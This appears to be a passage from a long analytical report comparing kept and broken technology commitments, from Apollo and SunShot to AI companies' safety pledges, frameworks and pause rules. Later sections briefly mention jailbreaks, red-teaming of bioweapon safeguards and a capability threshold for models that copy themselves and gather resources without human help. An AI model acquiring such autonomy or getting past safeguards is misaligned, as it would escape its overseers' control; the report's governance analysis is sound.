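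Todd's result also depends on the period. He writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so people who expected rapid progress look accurate on nearly every question. But these measures are connected, so their agreement over eighteen months is closer to one correct prediction than to a dozen. If progress had slowed, the same leaders' forecasts would have looked too optimistic, like those carmakers made in 2017.

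Not all forecasts from outside the companies were too low. Epoch AI, a research group, checked a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast was nearly exact on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%). On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the best model scored 72.6%. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

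### Why these dates did better than fusion's or cars'

AI has progressed more steadily than fusion partly because AI companies have had both rising budgets and a dependable way to turn money into better models. American fusion researchers had a schedule that Congress never funded. The National Ignition Facility was funded, but its experiments did not work as planned. Todd names four ways that companies improve models: training on more data, training by trial and error, letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and building better software around it. All four have kept working so far, and the first three can use more computing power. In a survey of experts described by Fortune (2025), more than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce human-level AI. They may still be right, but the approach has kept working for longer than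 most people expected.

The forecasts were also short-term. Six months ahead, a company may already be training the model that will fulfill its forecast, whereas Ford in 2016 still had to invent most of the car it had announced for 2021. NASA's engineers had a similar advantage in the samples described earlier, because they set official dates only after a preliminary design.

Leaders of AI companies can also see models before the public does. This gives their statements some value as inside forecasts, like the one Kennedy passed on to Congress. But it can mislead them, because they see their own staff using the newest tools. Amodei's 90% forecast came true first at his own company, while most other businesses were at less than half that share.

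Customers also tolerate more failure from coding agents than from self-driving taxis. A coding agent that fails half the time is still worth using because a programmer can read the result and throw it away, whereas a taxi that fails that often is useless. AI companies could therefore release something valuable early and improve it, while Waymo needed hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars were safe. This advantage shrinks when a forecast requires reliability. By April 2026, models could finish three-hour benchmark tasks 80% of the time, yet in October OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of real research tasks lasting two to four hours.

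Forecasts about jobs are less accurate for the same reason, since whole jobs contain many tasks on which failure has serious consequences. Altman has admitted that he may have overestimated how quickly AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs, according to the Tom's Guide article *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going*.

### Forecasts from people with something to sell

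Fortune noted in 2025 that predictions of human-level AI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware. A leader who expected slow progress would find it harder to raise that money and would be less likely to be running an AI company. This incentive explains why leaders erred toward optimism while nearly everyone else erred toward pessimism.

The forecasts still have some value. Todd's finding fits Farrell and Rabin's middle case, in which rough statements remain informative despite small exaggerations. A listener in March 2025 should have taken "three to six months" to mean "fairly soon, at least in companies like mine", which was more accurate than what most outsiders believed.

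Loose wording is a bigger problem, because a company can always meet a goal that it can define later. Altman has said that OpenAI would rather build an automated researcher and "define what that means" than satisfy everyone with a definition of human-level AI, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. A narrower goal is sensible, but a definition helps outsiders only if it comes before the result. In October 2025 OpenAI's goal was a "true" automated researcher. In September 2026 it described one that works "under human supervision", which could be easier to build.

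OpenAI will very probably announce by the end of March 2028 that it has met its goal of building an automated researcher. Whether outsiders will agree is much less certain. OpenAI already measures how often its agents finish tasks of a given length, so it could specify now the project length, in weeks, and the success rate that would qualify a system as an automated researcher.

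## What separates the commitments that were kept?

OpenAI announced that it had met its 2026 goal on the strength of its own definition and measurements, whereas anyone with a television could watch Apollo meet its deadline. The promises that were kept look so different that it helps to test possible explanations one at a time. The cases so far suggest seven features that might matter:

- The technology was already mature when the speaker made the promise.
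- The promiser controlled the result.
- The money was already committed.
- The promise had a single end point that outsiders could check.
- The deadline was near.
- Missing the date would cost the promiser something.
- An outside body kept score.

Researchers have tested only a few of the seven on larger samples, though all seven sound sensible and supporting cases are easy to find for each.

### Technology readiness

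NASA introduced technology readiness levels in the 1980s so that engineers could compare the maturity of different technologies. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. At level 4, a component works in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype of the system works in realistic conditions, and at level 7 it works in space. Equipment at level 9 has flown a successful mission.

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, used data on 28 NASA programs to test whether a program's starting readiness level predicts delay. They averaged the levels of each program's components, weighting them by cost, and rounded down because the least mature parts tend to delay the rest. They compared each program's planned length with its actual length.

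| Level at the start | Average overrun | Likely length of a 60-month plan |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 107 months |
| 5 | 57% | 94 months |
| 6 | 20% | 72 months |
| 7 | 19% | 71 months |
| 8 | 7% | 64 months |

Schedule overruns fall most between technology readiness levels 5 and 6, when engineers go from testing components to testing a prototype of the system. The curve that Dubos and colleagues fitted to the worst overruns falls from about 210% at level 4 to about 21% at level 8, so immature technology makes a delivery date less predictable as well as later. But there were only about six programs at each level, and at every level at least one finished almost exactly on schedule. Dubos and colleagues suspect that the punctual programs at levels 4 and 5 had a lot of slack in their plans, as Apollo did.

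One result in *A Mixed-Method Analysis of Schedule and Cost Growth in Defense Acquisition Programs* (Hans, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict this. The study followed 19 American weapons programs through GAO's annual reports from 2003 to 2017, and programs that began development with a larger share of mature technologies had higher cost growth. The AEHF military satellites, for example, had all 14 of their critical technologies mature, but their cost roughly doubled and their schedule grew from 111 months to 170. However, in the explanations GAO gave for overruns, immature technology was a major cause in the early years and testing problems were a major cause in the later ones.

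Part of the explanation is that Hans and colleagues measured total program cost, which falls when the military buys less. In 2006 GAO rated only one of the twelve critical technologies on the Navy's DD(X) destroyer as mature. The program's total cost later fell by 37%, but the Navy had cut its order from 32 ships to three, and the schedule had more than doubled in length. Satellite programs also distort the comparison. They tended to start with mature technology, but engineers cannot test a whole satellite in space before launch, so they find many problems late.

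Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015) found in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* that mature technology reduced delays in weapons programs but did not affect cost growth. A mature design, measured by the share of engineering drawings that were ready, reduced both. The evidence from spacecraft and weapons programs therefore mostly agrees on schedules.

Readiness levels don't measure reliability, which was the main obstacle for self-driving cars. A car that drives itself across a city while an engineer watches seems to qualify as level 6 or 7, because it is a prototype working in real conditions, but the engineer might still have to take over every thousand miles.

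### Motive, constraint and ability

Technology is only part of the reason companies miss their dates. Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan, in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?*, asked marketing executives at computer, software and telecommunications companies about the last product they had announced in advance. Of 113 products, 80 were late, by 9.3 weeks on average and by a year at worst.

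Wu and colleagues sorted the possible causes into three groups:

- **Motive.** Delays were longer when a company announced a product to answer or head off a rival. They were also longer when the new product threatened sales of the company's existing ones. Wu and colleagues had expected the opposite, because customers who are waiting for a new product stop buying the old one. They suggest that managers become reluctant to replace something that sells.
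- **Constraint.** Delays were shorter when the company dominated its market, or when its partners could punish it for being late. Both effects were weak. If neither were real, results this strong would still turn up about 8% of the time.
- **Ability.** Innovative products took longer than promised. Delays were shorter when a company's departments worked well together, which had the strongest effect of all, and when senior managers insisted on punctuality.

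The executives were describing their own companies and already knew whether the product had been late. An executive whose product slipped by six months may remember the departments as badly coordinated because of the delay. Only 16% of the people surveyed replied, and executives with embarrassing delays may have been less willing to.

The evidence on motive still helps forecasters judge whether a company ever meant to keep its date. A company that announces a product to stop customers from switching to a rival gets most of what it wants once they decide to wait.

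### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA, began in 1990. Congress heard at the outset that it would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. It finished in April 2003 for $2.7 billion, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) from NHGRI, the US agency that led the work.

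The Human Genome Project did not look easy, given its time frame and the available technology. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the 1988 planning committee, recalled that its members had not been sure 99.9% accuracy was possible. The finished sequence was 99.99% accurate.

Scientists on the Human Genome Project could divide the work into many similar pieces and share them among 20 centers, and any better method for reading one piece helped with all the others. The project also had five-year plans, so its leaders could check whether they were on course before the 2005 deadline. They revised the first plan in 1993 because progress had been faster than expected, according to the Department of Energy's *Research Goals*. After 1996 the centers released new sequence data rapidly, so outsiders could see how much had been sequenced.

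The end point was checkable, but looser than what most people would mean by "complete". A "finished" sequence could have no more than one error in 10,000 letters, and gaps only where existing technology could not read the DNA. Nearly 400 gaps remained, and the sequence covered about 99% of the gene-containing regions. A strict judge could call that partly delivered. But scientists had finished a first chromosome to this standard in 1999, so the project's leaders did not invent the standard at the end to declare success.

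### Operation Warp Speed

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Its stated goal was to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Regulators authorized two vaccines in December 2020, each about 95% effective, and the first Americans outside clinical trials received a dose on December 14.

According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Companies started large-scale manufacturing before their trials finished, so they had doses ready when regulators authorized the vaccines. They also adapted existing methods. Janssen, for example, had already used its approach in an Ebola vaccine, and all six companies told GAO that earlier experience had helped.

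The government also backed six vaccines using three different methods. By January 2021, GAO had rated two of them at level 8 on a medical version of the readiness scale, two at level 7 and two at level 6. Only the two at level 8 had met the date, so officials who picked one of the six at random would have had a one in three chance of meeting it.

By January 31, companies had released 63.7 million doses, or 21% of the 300 million goal. Meeting that goal required factories, supplies and trained workers for several vaccines at once, while the first goal required only one vaccine to succeed. Materials that used to arrive within a week were taking four to 12 weeks. The two companies with authorized vaccines had contracts to supply only 200 million doses by the end of March, so they would not have reached 300 million by January even if they had made every delivery on time.

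Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021) reports a GAO finding that vaccine distribution fell far short of "the 300 million doses by January" that the administration had promised. It isn't entirely clear whether the government promised all 300 million by January, because the wording GAO cites gives that month only for the first doses. Officials also missed a clearer goal of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of 2020. Law360's *Watchdog 'Deeply Troubled' By Gaps In Feds' Vaccine Rollout* puts the number of first doses given at 2.8 million.

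### SunShot

In 2011 the US Department of Energy launched the SunShot Initiative to make solar power competitive without subsidies by 2020. This meant cutting prices by about 75%, according to the department's *The SunShot Initiative's 2030 Goal*. For large solar farms the target was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, averaged over the life of the plant.

The Department of Energy declared its 2020 target for utility-scale solar met in September 2017, three years early. Solar power for homes and businesses had also become much cheaper, but it was still above its 2020 targets. Homes were at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour against a target of 10, and businesses were at 11 cents against a target of 8 (Department of Energy, *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved*, 2017).

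The Department of Energy had little control over the result. Its announcement, *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal* (2017), attributes the success mainly to cheap solar panels, and panel prices depend on a world market. Domestic costs such as labor and permits were harder to reduce.

In 2016, as the first goal came within reach, the department set a new target of 3 cents by 2030, and in March 2021 it moved the deadline up to 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Solar Energy Technologies Office Updated 2030 Goals for Utility-Scale Photovoltaics*. But Berkeley Lab (2025) put the average cost for large solar farms at 6 cents in 2024 without tax credits, up 25% since 2022. In July 2026 the investment bank Lazard estimated a range of 4 to 9.8 cents, according to DiGangi (2026) in *Renewables remain cheapest, but their LCOE is rising*, which put even the cheapest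 projects a third above the goal.

These two goals are close to a controlled comparison, because the department, the technology and the measure were the same, and the required pace was similar. A 75% cut over nine years is about 14% a year. Cutting costs from about 4.8 cents in 2022 (by Berkeley Lab's figures) to 3 cents in 2025 also required about 14% a year. The first goal benefited from a trend that the department did not control, and the second failed when the trend reversed.

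### Scoring the cases

The table scores these goals and one promise from each earlier group of cases. The scores describe the situation when the promise was made, except the money score, which covers the first year or two. Several scores are judgment calls.

| Commitment | Mature technology | Control | Money | Checkable | Within five years | Costly to miss | Outside scorekeeper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
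| Apollo: landing by end of 1969 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | On time |
| Genome project: sequence by 2005 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | On time |
| Warp Speed: first doses by January 2021 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | On time |
| SunShot: 6 cents by 2020 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | On time |
| EU: €20 billion of AI investment by 2020 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | On time |
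| OpenAI: research intern by September 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | On time, by its own definition |
| Warp Speed: 300 million doses by January 2021 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Late |
| SunShot: 3 cents by 2025 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Late |
| NCI: halve cancer deaths by 2000 | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Late |
| Congress: fusion plant by 2000 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Abandoned |
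| GM: driverless taxis at scale by 2019 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Abandoned |

The kept and failed commitments differ most in how mature the technology was. The cancer and fusion goals both failed, and both needed discoveries that nobody had made, while none of the six kept commitments did. Funding is the next clearest difference, since the only unfunded commitment failed.

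Control separates the kept commitments from the others much less clearly. The promiser had control in four of the six kept cases and three of the five others. Near deadlines were no more common among the kept commitments, with three cases in each group. This fits the evidence from weapons programs, in which shorter schedules overran by larger percentages. When short deadlines do go with success, as they often have for AI companies, it is probably because the work was already well advanced.

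A clear end point and independent measurement seem to matter more for finding out whether a promise was kept than for keeping it. Doctors and statisticians kept careful records of cancer deaths, but this did not reduce the number of deaths. Without independent measurement, though, the reported result is less reliable, because whoever made the promise can declare success.

The effect of penalties is hard to judge because few of those who made promises faced a serious penalty for breaking them. Operation Warp Speed's leaders faced the same pressure on both goals and met one.

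### Exceptions and small numbers

GM is the hardest case to fit to a simple rule. It had money, a short deadline and control of its own engineering, and its cars already drove on real streets. It still failed, because running a taxi business takes much more than a car that mostly works. A better test of maturity would be whether the technology has already worked at close to the promised scale and reliability. GM's cars would not have passed that test, but neither would the technology for Apollo or the genome project, both of which succeeded.

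Eleven cases are too few to settle the question. The strongest pattern in the table is that both promises that needed discoveries failed. Five of the eleven promises failed, so even if maturity had no effect, two promises picked at random would both be failures 18% of the time. With seven irrelevant features, each missing from two promises, the chance that at least one would show this pattern is about 75%. The cases are also not independent, since two pairs come from the same programs. The main support for maturity comes from the spacecraft and weapons samples, and the table is mainly useful for showing where maturity falls short as an explanation.

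People who make public commitments also choose their goals, which makes it harder to tell why some commitments were kept. Kennedy asked which space contests the United States could win before he picked one, and the EU set an investment target that it was likely to meet anyway. Some kept commitments were therefore already achievable when they were announced, and the features they share may be signs of an easy goal rather than causes of success. This is a serious problem for a government that wants to learn how to run programs, because copying Apollo's public deadline would not make its own goal feasible. It matters less to forecasters, because signs of an easy goal still predict delivery.

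Success can also lead to harder goals. When the Department of Energy had nearly met its first solar target, it set a harder one, and it later moved the new deadline up five years, to 2025. A forecaster who thought the 2025 goal more likely to be met because of the 2017 success would have been misled. Past success is good evidence about the next goal only if that goal is about as hard.

### What is visible on the day

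An announcement's wording and date are the easiest features to check on the day it is made, along with, usually, whether an outside body will measure the result. These features are weak predictors of delivery.

Maturity takes more work to judge. An outsider can ask what has already worked, at what scale, and who saw it. GAO's reports contain this information for many weapons programs, but a private company may show only its best demonstration. If no outsider can confirm that a prototype works, it is safer to start from the overruns at readiness levels 4 and 5 than from those at level 6.

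Whether a program will be funded is often clearer a few months after the announcement. Congress had not yet voted for the funds when Kennedy spoke, and the first budget after his speech was much stronger evidence of delivery than the speech. The first budget after George H. W. Bush's 1989 promise was equally strong evidence against delivery. Forecasters should allow for both funding and refusal on the day of an announcement, and revise their forecasts after the vote.

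Penalties for failing to deliver are often secret, as in Helion's contract with Microsoft. Motive is easier to guess, since a company that announces a product days after a rival's launch is probably responding to it. The strongest factor in Wu and colleagues' survey was how well a company's departments work together, which is almost impossible to judge from outside.

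## Have AI companies done what they promised on safety?

AI companies have kept only some of their safety promises, and the share counted as kept depends heavily on who does the scoring. These promises should be easy to keep by the last chapter's tests. Most involve publishing a document, testing a model, spending money or appointing someone, which require no new discoveries and are within the company's control.

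### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangerous behavior, known as red-teaming, and bring in outside experts to do the same
- share information about risks with governments and each other
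- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-made audio and images so that people can recognize them
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail
- research the risks that AI poses to society
- help build AI for problems such as climate change and cancer

The White House appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept their voluntary commitments, but Jennifer Wang and three co-authors did so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 companies on each. Two of the researchers scored separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only evidence that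 the companies had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was about 53%, although the abstract on the journal's page gives 52%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

Some points took little effort to earn. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the same government consortium. Eight companies made no audio or image models, so they got full marks on the commitment to label such content. Leaving those eight out of that commitment's scores would lower the overall average to about 50%.

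Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% in the study's abstract and 23% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir's score. The introduction lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero, but a table in the full version gives it a full score.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the scorers found no public document good enough to show that a company had done what the indicator describes, but the company may still have done it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and a company might have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights. The scores are therefore a rough lower limit on what the companies did.

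A score of one can also overstate what a company did. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard when a promise was vague, such as the one to "protect children". A year after the first companies signed, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

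Even perfect scores would not show that the pledges changed anything, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' practices before July 2023 or compare them with companies that had refused to sign. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it might have done anyway because it is good advertising. The first seven signers averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments. King and Lenox did compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with nonmembers, and found that members improved more slowly.

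### Publishing a safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that is much easier to check. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In it, each company had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what it would do if a model reached them.

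Ten of the 16 companies had published a safety policy by early 2025, judging by the list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI's was only a draft. IBM summarized its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu published nothing that METR counted.

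The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard. It checked every component of the promise, including the thresholds, and found that ten of the 16 companies had fallen short, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Its best grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. The share of companies that kept the promise is therefore 63% if any framework counts and 38% if only a complete one does.

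The companies that missed the date had still not caught up by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 companies with frameworks. The two additions, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original 16. NASA's late projects usually flew eventually because customers and contractors were waiting for them, but nobody was waiting for these documents in the same way.

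xAI did finish, after missing a second date. Its February draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The company gave itself until May 10, 2025, to publish a final version and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The finished framework from xAI (2025) is dated August 20, more than three months after the second deadline and six months after the first.

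### Reports that arrive after the model

A safety report is most useful before people start using a model. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a short account of the model's abilities and test results, until mid-April. xAI released Grok 4 that July without any safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

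Google had a similar problem in February 2026, when it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the older evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along. Google has not confirmed this, but whether a reporting promise applies can depend on what the company chooses to call a new model.

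### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A new team called Superalignment would use it over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI continued alignment research in other teams, but this promise counts as abandoned.

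OpenAI's pledge was always smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied to the computing power the company had in mid-2023, and its total was growing quickly. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and that amount tripled every year, it would use 4,000 units over four years. The team would get 20 units a year, or 80 in total, which is 2% of what the company used.

The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company, counts Superalignment as the first of four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years. A team can close for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, such as a reorganization. Outsiders could easily see that the team had closed, but they had to rely on leaks to learn whether it was getting the computing power OpenAI had promised.

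### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic publishes the most detailed record any company keeps of its own safety promises. In February 2026 it began a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic (2026) lists each change to the goals, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old wording, so outsiders can judge whether the company met each goal as first written. As of the latest update, on October 19, the company had set 12 dated goals.

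| Goal | First date | What Anthropic recorded | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 | Early |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Complete by April 2 | Completed |
| Plan and cost a highly secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | Date moved to September 30, then met | Moved, then completed |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Complete by July 8 | Completed |
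| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met | Completed |
| Systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly done, dropped October 19 | Retired |
| Automated red-teaming that matches outside testers | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 | Early |
| Policy proposal on outside evaluators inside AI companies | December 15, 2026 | – | Pending |
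| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | – | Pending |
| Central monitoring of internal AI development | January 1, 2027 | – | Pending |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | – | Pending |
| Broad security improvements | July 1, 2027 | – | Pending |

Seven of the goals are closed, and Anthropic says it completed six of them. Only three clearly met their original deadlines. The log entries for two others are dated one day and seven days after their deadlines but don't show when the work ended, so between 43% and 71% of the closed goals were met on time.

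Anthropic postponed one goal, the secure research environment, ten days before it was due, explaining that it had shifted people to more urgent security work. The work was planned to take about six weeks and took six months. That is a proportionally larger overrun than any of the 18 missile programs had, although it is a much smaller matter in absolute terms. The company also admitted that it had not focused on the physical security controls in its original description.

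Anthropic retired the constitution goal 18 days after it was due. The constitution sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The company had run a new check on samples of its training data and stopped because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which is a sensible reason. But Anthropic also said it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended, so "partly delivered" is the fairest rating for this goal.

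Anthropic said how confident it was about some of its goals, which is rare in public promises. It was "highly confident" about the two goals due in April, writing a report and starting some projects, and it finished both. It had "moderate confidence" in the red-teaming goal and in much of the constitution goal, and finished only the red-teaming goal. Four cases are too few to show whether the company's confidence is well calibrated, but they are consistent with good calibration.

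Anthropic set these goals, wrote the tests for them and judged the results. The red-teaming goal had the clearest test. Anthropic compared its automated system with outside testers who were trying to get past the company's safeguards against biological weapons. Across 24 comparisons, the system matched the best human submission once and beat it 23 times. Anthropic could have failed this test, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the result. Anthropic gives the unredacted roadmap to its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee it, which provides some check on the public version.

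Two of the 12 goals allow Anthropic to decide against going further, and it would miss them only by saying nothing. For the framework on the pace of AI development, Anthropic will either publish a proposal or explain why it decided not to. The data-retention goal had a similar follow-up step, which Anthropic satisfied by announcing that it would not set a new goal.

### A promise to an attorney general

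OpenAI made one of its promises to an official who can take it to court. On October 27, 2025, while OpenAI was converting its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation, its nonprofit parent signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). The agreement gave the nonprofit a year to add a director who does not also sit on the company's board. Delaware's attorney general similarly required at least two such directors, including the chair of the safety committee, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

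OpenAI met the deadline about six weeks early. On September 9, 2026, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's center for AI standards. The foundation said he would also join its safety committee and attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

The promise had a date, a number that anyone could count and an enforcer, all of which the White House commitments lacked. It was also easy to keep, since a board can appoint a director in an afternoon, so it is weak evidence on whether the threat of a lawsuit would make a company keep a harder promise. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. It also doubts that OpenAI has given the safety committee enough staff and resources, as the agreement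 requires. The agreement sets no number for these, so the two sides can argue indefinitely about whether OpenAI has complied.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts assigned the grades using evidence available by June 3. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out, so the grades are likely to be strict.

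| Company | Overall grade | Score | Winter 2025 grade | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

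These grades measure how safe the companies' practices look, not whether the companies kept their promises. A company can get a poor grade without breaking any promise. xAI eventually published the framework it had promised in Seoul, but the institute found no procedure in it linking dangerous test results to release decisions. Z.ai and Mistral, which made the same promise, still had no full framework in mid-2026.

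The index and the White House study rank the same three companies highest but differ on whether Anthropic or OpenAI comes first. Both rely mainly on published documents, so companies that publish a lot score better, and the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The index also uses a survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer it. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

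### What the law now requires

Some of these promises are now legal requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, as quoted by METR. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report an incident. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

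The legal deadline seems to have prompted xAI to act. The company was six months late with the framework it had promised in Seoul, but the version it updated on December 30, two days before the California law took effect, states that it complies with that law (xAI, 2025).

A company still writes the framework that the law obliges it to follow. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate compliance document for California that is much less detailed than its voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. The state could fine the company for violating the compliance document but not for violating the voluntary policy. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was roughly $20 billion a year in early 2026, and at that rate a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

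The laws don't require companies to spend any particular amount on alignment research, so a pledge like OpenAI's 20% would be as hard to enforce today as it was in 2023. Illinois's audits will at least stop companies from grading their own compliance with their frameworks, but an auditor can only check whether a company follows the framework it wrote.

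## Do AI companies stop when their own safety rules say so?

The most expensive rule in a safety framework is usually the pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model until required protections are in place. A company can choose when to publish a document, but it can't schedule when a model will turn out to be dangerous and require a pause. The company then has to give up sales while its rivals carry on. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to act on it. OpenAI's rule applied in August 2026, and the company stopped part of its work for a few weeks.

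### Anthropic's if-then promise

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when its models did little besides chat. It did not know which dangers later models would bring, so it wrote conditional rules. If a model passed a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely blank (Anthropic, 2026).

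Safeguards had to come first, so a company with a dangerous model and no safeguards would have to pause. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic restated this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The commitment did not depend on what rivals were doing.

The 2024 version also changed what would trigger the rules, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Originally, a model that could copy itself and gather resources without human help would have required ASL-3. Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not justify ASL-3, and made them a "checkpoint" that called for more testing. It also allowed up to six months between full evaluations instead of three. The new version was stricter in one respect, because staff now had to make a positive case that a model was well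 short of each threshold instead of only running preset tests.

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. The protections included filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

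Anthropic kept its promise here on suspicion alone. But the company says the protections came at a reasonable cost, and it had them ready, so it could release the model. The episode therefore does not show whether Anthropic would have delayed the release without them.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

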